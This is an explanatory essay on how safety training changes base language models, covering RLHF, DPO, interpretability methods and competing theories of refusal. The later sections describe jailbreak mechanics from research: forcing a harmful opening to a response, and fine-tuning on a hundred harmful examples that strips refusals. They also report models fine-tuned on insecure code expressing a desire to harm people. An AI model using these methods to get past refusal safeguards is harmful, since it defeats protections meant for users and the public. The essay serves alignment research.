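# Whether safety training is a thin layer over a language model's tendency to continue text

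## Base models, safety training and the tools for looking inside

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build a chat assistant in two phases. In pretraining, they train the network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they teach the base model to answer as an assistant. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. The finished model is called an aligned, chat or instruction-tuned model.

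Researchers disagree about how safety training changes a base model. It may add a mechanism that competes with the model's tendency to continue text, select one of the many kinds of text the model can already continue, or substantially change the network's internal computation. Judging between these views requires knowing roughly how the training works and what experiments on a network's internals can and cannot establish.

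### Continuing text

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A typical pretraining run uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more of web pages, books, code and documents, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026).

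This objective treats a question like any other passage. On the web, an answer often follows a question, but so do further questions, multiple-choice options and off-topic forum replies. A base model that predicts well spreads its probability over all of these according to how well each fits the text so far, and this disposition is the continuation tendency.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, with InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. It followed a question about the purpose of a list in a short program with four lettered options, as in a multiple-choice exam. It continued a nonsensical question about eating socks after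 meditation with more questions and mock-mystical answers. The team chose the prompts to illustrate this behaviour but did not select among the outputs. GPT-3 answered the programming question about half the time, so the base model can answer questions, but it also continues them in other plausible ways.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) traces the extra questions to the lists of questions in the training data. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts how such a line would continue on a random web page.

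A base model's predictions depend on the context, so a different context can make it behave like an assistant with no further training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the traditional method, which is to format the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, perhaps after some earlier helpful exchanges, and let the model complete the assistant's part. The model is still predicting text, but the most likely continuation is now a helpful reply. Base models have also changed since GPT-3. Lambert notes that midtraining (a stage late in pretraining with a different mix of data) and better data in general are making them more flexible, so a recent base model is less purely a predictor of web text than GPT-3 was.

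### From base model to assistant

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts, pair each with an answer they want, and continue training the model to predict the next token, now on those answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, and a team of about 40 contractors wrote the answers. In safety training, some of the pairs consist of a harmful request and a refusal. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this a per-token update, meaning that each step raises the probability of one particular token given the tokens before it, and the training never compares whole answers with each other. The visible effect is still large. When the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues a half-sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it gives the right name and then moves on to the governor of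 Florida, an executive order and a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that has had full post-training, replies to the same words in two tidy sentences.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole responses. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and people rank them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers four to nine answers at a time. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to score each answer so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer. Under the usual formula, an answer that scores one point higher than another should be preferred about 73% of the time. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. InstructGPT, the best-known early model trained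 this way, did not yet have safety training in the sense used here. Its labellers put helpfulness first during training, the model followed most harmful instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues left refusals to later work.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how to train the language model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one not. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, measured against a frozen earlier copy of the model, and the step is larger when the current model ranks the pair wrongly. Developers don't need to sample new text during training, so the method takes relatively little computation. Lambert describes it as the dominant method among open models in 2024.

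Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that neither demonstrations nor RLHF naturally supplies examples of a model beginning a harmful answer and then refusing. People do not write such answers for demonstrations, and during RLHF a model that already refuses from its first word almost never produces one.

Safety training once took very little computation compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pretraining GPT-3, against 4.9 for the supervised stage and 60 for the reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) concluded that the later training mostly "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do, because it used under 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. This is only suggestive, since a small amount of training can in principle change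 a network a good deal. The figure is also out of date. By Lambert's count, instruction data grew from roughly ten thousand examples for InstructGPT to about a million for Tülu 3 in 2024, and developers now run long reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. One such run, for the open model Olmo 3.1, took about 28 days on 224 processors.

### An objective with an anchor

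Reward alone makes a bad target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that a model which maximised nothing else would end up giving all its probability to the single highest-scoring response, or to the few that tie for first place. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

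Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference, and KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence, so the model stays close to the reference when β is large and is shaped mainly by the reward when β is small. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the same objective covers training on human preferences and on checkable answers, and only the source of the reward differs.

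The best possible π has a known form. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines: fix a prompt x, require the probabilities of all responses y to sum to one, and set the derivative of the objective to zero. The logarithm of each response's new probability then equals the logarithm of its old probability, plus its reward r divided by β, plus a constant that is the same for every response. Hence

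π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

or, in words, aligned probability is proportional to base probability times exp(reward/β). Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Two responses with equal rewards keep exactly the relative odds they had before. And no finite reward brings a possible response down to zero, or lifts an impossible one above it.

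The term "base" is imprecise here. Rafailov and colleagues follow the normal practice of using the model after supervised fine-tuning as the reference, so the reference already differs from the pretrained model before the penalty applies. Ouyang and colleagues also tried plain GPT-3 as the reference and got similar results on the benchmarks they tracked.

For example, suppose the reference model in the formula is the base model, and that each response to some harmful request either complies or refuses. The base model complies with probability 0.9, so the odds of refusing are 1 to 9. If every refusal earns 5β more reward than every compliant answer, training multiplies those odds by e⁵, about 148, which raises them to about 16.5 to 1. The aligned model therefore refuses 94% of the time.

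If something earlier in the text makes compliance a far more natural continuation, with base odds of 999 to 1 in its favour, the same reward advantage still multiplies the odds of refusing by 148, but this raises them to only about 0.15 to 1. The aligned model then refuses 13% of the time. Restoring refusal to 94% in this context would require a reward advantage of about 9.7β.

| Base odds, complying to refusing | Reward advantage of refusing | Probability of refusal after training |
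|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 5β | 94% |
| 999 to 1 | 5β | 13% |
| 999 to 1 | 9.7β | 94% |

The example simplifies real training in important ways. A reward model sees the prompt along with the answer, so the advantage of refusing may well grow in contexts where compliance comes easily. If so, the second row is too pessimistic. Developers average the objective over the prompts they train on, so the formula does not guarantee the outcome in a context unlike any of those, which depends on how the network generalises. Real algorithms also only approximate the optimum. Korbak and colleagues treat choosing a target distribution and reaching it as separate problems.

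Some developers also periodically reset the reference model to the current model during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds with a reset between each have the same optimum as a single round with β divided by k. Two rounds at an advantage of 5β would multiply the odds of refusal by e¹⁰, enough for about 96% refusal even in the 999-to-1 context. The equivalence holds only for the ideal solution, but in the paper's experiments, resets gave clearly better true reward than a lower β.

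A more basic limit is that the formula describes only a distribution over outputs, and very different mechanisms can produce the same distribution. The formula could hold for a network with a separate refusal mechanism that counteracts an unchanged continuation mechanism, or for a network that training had completely rebuilt. Telling these apart requires examining the network's internals.

### The parts of a transformer

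Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers, a vector called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, so the final vector is the sum of the initial representation and every layer's output.

Attention heads and feed-forward neurons both write to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then copies a weighted mixture of their information to the current position. Feed-forward neurons work on each position separately. A neuron becomes active to the degree that the stream contains a certain pattern, then adds its own vector, scaled by that activity.

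After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each possible next token. It turns these into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one. Adding 5 to one token's logit therefore multiplies its odds against any other token by e⁵, the same factor that a reward advantage of 5β gave above. Researchers therefore like to measure effects as differences between logits. Contributions to the stream add up, and so do their effects on the logits, apart from a normalising step near the end. The match with the reward formula is purely arithmetic and gives no reason to expect that a single component of the aligned model adds the 5.

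### Interventions and what they prove

An attention head that is active whenever the model refuses may not cause the refusal. It might be responding to the topic, or to a decision made elsewhere in the model. To show that the head affects refusal, a researcher has to change its activity and see whether the output changes.

The simplest such test is ablation, which means switching a component off and checking whether the behaviour persists. The crude version sets the component's output to zero, which has no special meaning inside the network and may never occur there. *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for examining reward models, warns that zero ablation by construction takes a network outside its normal range. If refusals then disappear, the component may have produced them, or the ablation may have disrupted something else. Replacing the output with its average over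 many texts disturbs the network somewhat less.

Activation patching is more selective. In the method described by Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the researcher chooses two similar prompts that lead to different behaviour, runs the model on one and saves its internal activity, then runs it on the other while overwriting a chosen component with the saved values. For refusal, the pair might be a harmful request that the model refuses and a similarly worded harmless one that it answers. If the model stops refusing when an attention head's activity is copied from the harmless run into the harmful run, the head's normal activity was necessary for refusing. If the model refuses the harmless request when the head's activity is copied from the harmful run, that activity was sufficient. The two labels are easy to swap, and a figure caption in the review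 *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) pairs them with the opposite directions.

A component can pass a test of necessity and fail a test of sufficiency, or the reverse. If refusal requires both A and B, disrupting either one stops it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either is enough, restoring one brings refusal back, but disrupting only one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the first case with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head carries "Nobel" forward to the next position, where a neuron combines it with "Peace" and raises the score of "Prize". Tests of necessity identify the head, the neuron and both words. Tests of sufficiency, applied to one component at a time, identify only the neuron, because it already holds what the earlier parts contributed. So a late component that can restore a behaviour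 by itself may only hold the results of earlier computation.

A weak result from an ablation is poor evidence that a component is unimportant, because other components may compensate for its loss. Some attention heads do little until another head is switched off, and then take over part of its job. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. If a head normally adds 5 to the logit of the first word of a refusal, and backup heads restore 3.5 when it is switched off, the researcher sees a drop of only 1.5. The odds of that word fall by a factor of about 4.5, although the head itself had raised them by a factor of about 148.

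How components are connected also matters to the question of competing mechanisms. Head A might influence refusal only through head B, or it might act on the output directly while B receives A's signal and boosts or cancels it. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these arrangements, because a change to A spreads to everything after it. Path patching separates them by letting the change reach only one chosen component.

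Every patching result also depends on the prompts used. Patching finds the components that handle the difference between two texts and misses components that the model uses equally for both. If the harmful prompts are about chemistry and the harmless ones about cooking, a component that only detects chemistry will look like a detector of harm. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend using narrow contrasts to search for components and a much wider range of prompts to confirm what those components do.

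Scaling multiplies a component's output by a chosen factor. A factor of zero is ablation, a factor of one changes nothing, and factors in between or above one show whether the behaviour strengthens and weakens with the component's output. A smooth response in both directions is better evidence that the component contributes to the behaviour than seeing the behaviour break under ablation alone, though large factors again push the network into states it never reaches by itself.

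Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream, or subtracts one, while the model runs. *An Introduction to Character Training* places it between prompting and training, as a way to change the model's internal state without updating its weights. Marks and colleagues cite experiments by Templeton and colleagues (2024), who took internal features that are strongly active on text in which people show sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm, injected them into an assistant, and got the corresponding behaviour. This shows that a direction can cause a behaviour at the strength applied. To find out whether the model relies on that direction without steering, researchers have to remove it from ordinary runs and see whether the behaviour disappears.

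## Three views of what safety training does

Written in logarithms, the reward formula adds a term for the reward to a term for the reference model. On the opposition view, this sum also describes the inside of the network, which has one mechanism favouring continuation and another favouring refusal. On the selection view, which is closer to the Bayesian reading, the network is a single predictor that has changed its estimate of what kind of text it is producing. On the restructuring view, later training may have rebuilt the computation behind both terms, and the sum describes only the network's output.

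### Continuation against refusal

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, asked why models such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 still gave harmful answers after extensive safety training. They proposed two causes, and the opposition view grew out of one of them, which they called competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, but some prompts force a choice between refusing and giving a response that the first two kinds of training strongly favour. For example, if a response has already begun compliantly, pretraining favours continuing it, because pretraining text rarely contains a speaker who starts to help and then abruptly declines. Wei and colleagues did not expect larger models to solve this, because the conflict lies in what developers optimise for.

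Their other proposed cause, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to interpret a request in a form it was never trained to refuse. This kind of failure involves no conflict inside the model. A harmful answer is therefore weak evidence of such a conflict, because the refusal mechanism may have been overridden or may never have become active.

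The team could use these models only through a chat interface, so it could observe only their behaviour. Two training objectives can conflict even if the resulting network handles every case with a single mechanism. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a further claim about the mechanisms themselves. They argue that training on next-token prediction gives a network an inherent drive to continue its input coherently, that alignment training tries to redirect this drive towards refusal, and that the jailbreak they study succeeds because the two compete. They report that two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, have some attention heads that promote continuation and others that promote refusal.

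They did not examine the base versions of these models, and that leaves a gap. The opposition view needs three things to be true:

1. The continuation mechanism exists in the base model.
2. It survives later training, so that the same components still do the same job in the aligned model.
3. It causally opposes refusal on the same input, so that weakening either side shifts the outcome towards the other.

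Without the first condition, the pull towards compliance could come from instruction training. Wei and colleagues list instruction following as a separate objective, and GPT-3 often responded to a question with more questions. The tendency to answer whatever the user asks comes largely from post-training. If that tendency is what competes with refusal, two parts of post-training are in conflict, and the continuation tendency may have little to do with the conflict.

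Fine-tuning can change a head's function without changing its place in the network, so the second condition doesn't follow from the fact that fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. The third condition rules out a simple switch, in which the model uses one set of components when it complies and another when it refuses, and the two never act against each other. Deng and colleagues provide evidence on the third condition for one family of jailbreaks. Testing the other two requires a comparison with the base model.

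### The superficial alignment hypothesis

One of the selection view's two sources is the claim that a model learns little after pretraining. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

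To test this, they fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote 200 themselves. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers judged the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, Claude's in 46%, those of Google's Bard in 58%, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. The workers also tended to prefer the model's answers to those of Alpaca 65B, a model of the same size with 52 times as many training examples. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers improved the results, while more data of the same kind did not clearly help.

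These were the leading systems of April 2023, so the comparison is now out of date. It offered little evidence about safety even then. Thirteen of the thousand training prompts were toxic or malicious, and the team wrote full or partial refusals for them. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit.

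*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same recipe to the 7B base version of Llama 2, with less encouraging results. The model's average harm score on a set of harmful requests rose from 3.84 to 4.63, while Meta's chat version scored 1.00. The model had probably learned to answer questions, including harmful ones. A thousand examples seem to teach a model to respond like an assistant more reliably than they teach it to refuse harmful requests.

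Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, challenged the main evidence, the preference comparisons. They trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on Zhou and colleagues' thousand general examples and another on a thousand worked problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. The first copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the second solved 46.5%, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the first copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24%. Because a judge can prefer a chatbot's style to correct answers, preference comparisons cannot show that a thousand examples are enough.

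They also trained models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing amounts of data. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each case. Under such a law, every tenfold increase in data multiplies performance by the same factor. On mathematics and on questions that require several steps, errors of format had largely levelled off after 100 examples, but errors of reasoning kept falling. Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

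Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends on what the hypothesis means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) complain in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats". Supporters offered three kinds of evidence that seemed unrelated: a model can adapt to a task from a few examples, through changes to a few parameters, or with a well-designed prompt and no training. Critics took the hypothesis to predict that performance soon stops improving, and then showed that it doesn't.

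Their replacement comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. A task T consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at performance δ is the length of the shortest program P whose average score is at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The conditional complexity, written C(T_δ | θ), is the same quantity when the program can also use a model's weights θ. Without a model, a program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems has to contain everything needed to understand English and plan a solution. If it can call a good language model, it may need little more than a prompt. The restated hypothesis is that, for many tasks of practical interest, complexity is large without the model and small with it. The team found no principled cut-off for "small" or for a high enough score,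 so they report the whole trade-off between program length and performance.

No procedure can compute the shortest program in general, so the team wrote three kinds of program, matching the three kinds of evidence, and treated their lengths as upper bounds on the shortest length. Each program contains a compressed prompt, compressed examples for fine-tuning the model, or a small set of extra weights. Standard software libraries do not count towards the length.

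The base models were SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B. Unaided, they scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. On English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.63 to 34.43. The best results on following precise instructions took slightly over 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes).

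Post-training greatly shortened the program needed for good performance. The base version of Olmo3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to get its best score on GSM8K. For the post-trained version, anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. This may be partly because the post-training data included the training sets for these benchmarks.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues can now answer the objection about saturation, since the definition allows that a few hundred bytes may be enough for 72% even if the last few points require vastly more information. This answer works, but the remaining hypothesis is weaker than the original. It says that pretraining makes good performance reachable with little additional information, which is compatible with post-training adding a good deal. On mathematics, the team's programs for SmolLM3 reached at most 58.4% from the base model and 82.8%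 from the post-trained one.

The restatement also has limited bearing on safety. The main experiments did not include refusal, and the team write "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with the safety literature. More importantly, program length measures the smallest addition to a model that would produce a behaviour, but actual training might rewrite half the network to get a behaviour that 500 bytes could have produced.

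### Selecting a character

The selection view also draws on the idea that base models are simulators. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compare a dialogue agent to a player in a game of twenty questions. Unlike a person who plays fairly, the model doesn't choose an object at the start and stick to it. If the user asks it to reveal the object, then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. They suggest that the model similarly maintains a distribution over characters that fit the conversation so far, and that each new piece of text narrows this distribution.

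Shanahan and colleagues therefore reject the idea that a jailbreak reveals what the model is really like. They write that "there is no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". A jailbreak does show that a base model can produce unpleasant characters, since its training text contains plenty of them. If they are right, it is misleading to think of safety training as a layer over a truer self. However, they were writing about base models and deliberately set reinforcement learning aside.

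Marks and colleagues, at Anthropic, extend this view to finished assistants with their persona selection model, which they do not claim is original. They propose that pretraining teaches the network to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then elicits one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. On this account, a refusal is what the Assistant would say, given the network's model of the Assistant's personality and values.

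The account explains forced openings without assuming that safety training competes with the tendency to continue text. If the text shows the Assistant already complying, the most likely continuation is that it keeps complying. Wei and colleagues' explanation fits the same behaviour equally well.

The persona account explains more about how training generalises than its rival does. If training makes a model more like whatever character would have written the training answers, the context of those answers should matter a lot. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests. The models then expressed a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Training on essentially the same answers did not have this broad effect when the requests openly asked for insecure code. Writing insecure code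 on request is consistent with being helpful, whereas inserting it unasked suggests malice or incompetence. There is no obvious reason to expect this difference if training only adds a mechanism that competes with continuation.

In its strictest form, the selection view holds that fine-tuning only conditions a predictor on new evidence about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues consider this somewhat too strong. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, and had it continue the user's text. It gave a probability of 88% to the outcome that led to the harmless task and 1% to the other outcome. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically stayed near 50% for each. The Assistant was not speaking in this text, so a predictor that had only revised its idea of the Assistant should not have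 favored either outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also always changed the subject when continuing a plain document that began to explain how to make a biological weapon.

They suggest several ways to accommodate such results. The Assistant's traits may leak into other text, or post-training may add something like a content filter to the simulation. The second suggestion concedes much to the opposition view, which describes something very close to a predictor with a filter that blocks some of its output.

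### Building new computation

The restructuring view is that post-training can teach a model to do things that no prompt or character would have brought out of the base model, and that there is no reason in principle why refusal should be an exception. One piece of evidence is the steady gains in reasoning that Raghavendra and colleagues found. Marks and colleagues cite another, a study in which small pretrained models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. They also cite a study that points the other way, in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes uncommon in pretraining data. Other comparisons they cite found internal features specific to post-trained models, some related to refusal, though in one study these made up less than 1% of the total.

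On this view, the amount of new computation depends on the training. A few thousand demonstrations might change little, while long reinforcement learning might change a lot. The content of the training matters too. Qi and colleagues observed that standard safety data contains almost no responses that begin harmfully and then recover. A model trained on such data may well fail to recover, but the data would be the cause, and different data could produce a different mechanism. Marks and colleagues expect much larger post-training runs to make assistants less like their base models. They add that post-training grew substantially during 2025, but the persona account did not become noticeably worse at predicting behaviour.

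The most awkward evidence about refusal comes from Chen and colleagues. They froze all the transformer layers of a base Llama-2 model and trained only an adjustment to the output layer, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. The training minimised the KL divergence between the modified model's next-token probabilities and those of the chat model. Because the transformer layers stayed frozen, any gain had to come from using the base model's existing representations differently.

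| Llama-2 7B | GSM8K accuracy | Truthful and informative answers | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 3.84 |
| Base model with new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Chat model | 23.0% | 68% | 1.00 |

The new output layer reproduced all of the safety gain but only about half of the gain in mathematics. In one example, the modified model used the chat model's step-by-step style on a word problem but added three numbers incorrectly.

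So refusing these requests required no new computation in the layers themselves. The base model must already have represented enough about a request for a single matrix to pick out the harmful ones. This is evidence that restructuring wasn't needed, but Meta's training may still have produced the same behaviour by altering every layer. The experiment also doesn't distinguish between the other two views, since an output layer that raises the logits of refusing words could be selecting a character or overriding a continuation.

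Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no reason to define superficial knowledge as whatever a change to the output layer can extract. When they tried the method with Olmo3 7B on GSM8K, it produced neither short programs nor high accuracy. Their criticism applies to the conclusion that reasoning gains are deep and does not undermine the result on refusal.

### Four meanings of "thin"

People who call safety training thin may mean any of four things. They may mean that the aligned model differs from its base model only in the first few tokens of a response, or that a small number of heads or neurons carry refusal. They may mean that the model refuses using concepts the base model already had, and that training added little to its representations. Or they may mean that a little more fine-tuning or a small intervention can undo the training.

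None of these guarantees the others. The layers of Chen and colleagues' modified Llama 2 are frozen, so it has no new internal representations, and it differs from the base model in a single component. But that component acts at every position in the response, even though the gap it closes is widest in about the first ten tokens.

Safety training could change a network extensively and still leave its predictions different from the base model's only in the first few tokens of a response. Once a response has opened with a refusal, even the base model may predict that the refusal will continue, because the preceding text makes that likely. The two models would then agree on the later tokens.

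How easily safety training can be undone is also a poor guide to how much it changed the model. Training might add new computation in every layer that still fails when someone disables only the last step. Or the model might reuse a concept of harm it already had, but act on it through so many redundant attention heads that refusal is hard to remove. Chen and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples compromised a model's safety, but they also found that such damage can be easy to reverse. When they reattached their separately stored adjustment to a model that had lost its alignment, they recovered 88% of the effect, with no loss on a test of general knowledge.

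The opposition view does not require safety training to be thin in any of these senses. A large, new and robust refusal mechanism could still compete with a continuation mechanism that training had left unchanged. The view would be wrong if training had dismantled the continuation mechanism, or if that mechanism had never acted against refusal.

### What each view predicts

Jailbreaks alone cannot show which view is right, because all three views can explain why a model gives a harmful answer when the opening of its reply is forced. The model's tendency to continue text may outweigh its tendency to refuse, the opening may imply a compliant character, or training may never have taught the model to recover from such an opening. The views differ more clearly in their predictions about how the trained model compares with the base model and what happens when researchers intervene on the network.

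| Test | Opposition view | Selection view | Restructuring view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token depth | Shallow if refusal acts mainly on the opening and continuation governs the rest | Shallow once the text has made clear which character is speaking | Varies with the training, and can extend through the whole response |
| Activity on a harmful request | Separate components push towards continuing and refusing at the same time | Representations of the speaker's character determine whether the model refuses | Refusal relies on computation that the base model lacks |
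| Comparison with the base model | The continuation components are the same, and a refusal mechanism is new or stronger | Almost everything is shared, including the concepts behind refusal | Differences are substantial and grow with the amount and kind of training |
| Switching refusal off | The base model's preferred continuation returns | A different character answers, such as an assistant with fewer scruples | The original behaviour may not return, because its mechanism has changed |
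| Changing the training method | The refusal side becomes stronger or weaker, and continuation stays intact | The model settles on a different character, or on the same one more firmly | The mechanism itself changes |

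## How far into a response safety training reaches

The prediction about token depth is the easiest of these to test, because it requires only the probabilities that an aligned model and its base model assign to the same text. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of a response. They studied the base and chat versions of two small open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. They took their requests from HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 judged whether each response was harmful.

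### What the opening does by itself

The chat models began nearly all their refusals with the same few phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on another benchmark in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*. Every refusal that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave to their 50 harmful requests began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill".

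Qi and colleagues then tested how much effect such an opening has without safety training. They made the base models start their answers with a stock phrase and then continue freely. The table shows the share of answers that were harmful.

| Opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

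For the Llama base model, the apology alone reduces the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of about 13, and adding the refusal reduces them by a further factor of about 8. The standard for harmlessness is fairly loose, since a response that wanders off topic also counts as harmless. Even so, training could produce most of the visible safety by changing a few tokens and leaving the rest of the response to the base model, which Qi and colleagues call a shortcut.

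The selection view and the opposition view both predict the numbers in the table. On the selection view, the opening identifies the speaker as someone who refuses, and the base model can already continue text from such a speaker. A fuller opening makes the identification firmer. On the opposition view, safety training supplies the opening, and the tendency to continue text then completes the refusal. The table does rule out a version of the opposition view in which continuing text always works against refusal. The model continues a refusal as readily as any other text, so the continuation tendency can oppose refusal only when the text so far points towards compliance.

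### Divergence token by token

The existence of a shortcut does not prove that training takes it. To find out, Qi and colleagues needed text on which the two models would disagree if training had reached beyond the opening. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests. They then gave both models the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and compared their predictions for token k:

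D(k) = average of KL(aligned prediction for token k ‖ base prediction for token k)

In this test, both models only predict each next token of a harmful answer that is already written. At position 30, for example, the aligned model predicts what follows the first 29 tokens. If it had learned to break off there, it would give a high probability to refusal words to which the base model gives a low one, and the divergence would be large. Qi and colleagues found that, in both model families, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than over the later ones.

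The pattern is similar when a response is made to start with tokens from a harmful answer. With five such tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful answer in 42.1% of cases. The rate rose to 51.5% with ten tokens, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the effect therefore comes from the first ten tokens, and the rate levels off well short of 100%. The remaining 43% may include late recoveries due to safety training, but it may also include answers that the base model would have kept harmless. Telling these apart would require the base model's rate from the same starting points.

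The team also tested the effect of limiting how much fine-tuning changes the opening of a response. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%, and its predictions for the first tokens changed the most. When the team repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty for changing the predictions for the first five tokens and a much weaker one for later tokens, the rate reached only 4.6%. Keeping the opening intact is evidently enough to preserve most refusals when the model writes freely. The result doesn't show what the model would do if someone forced it past the opening.

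Later measurements on other models mostly agree with this picture. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that on harmful requests, the KL divergence between the aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B and its base model is about 1.8 at the start of the response and about 0.5 later on. The paper objects that KL divergence averages over the whole vocabulary and so hides which words differ in probability between the two models. It instead looks for "base-favored tokens", which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does at the same point in the same text.

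| Context | Base-favored tokens, first three positions | From about position 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with a forced opening | 45 | 35 |
| Ordinary instruction | 30 | 25 |

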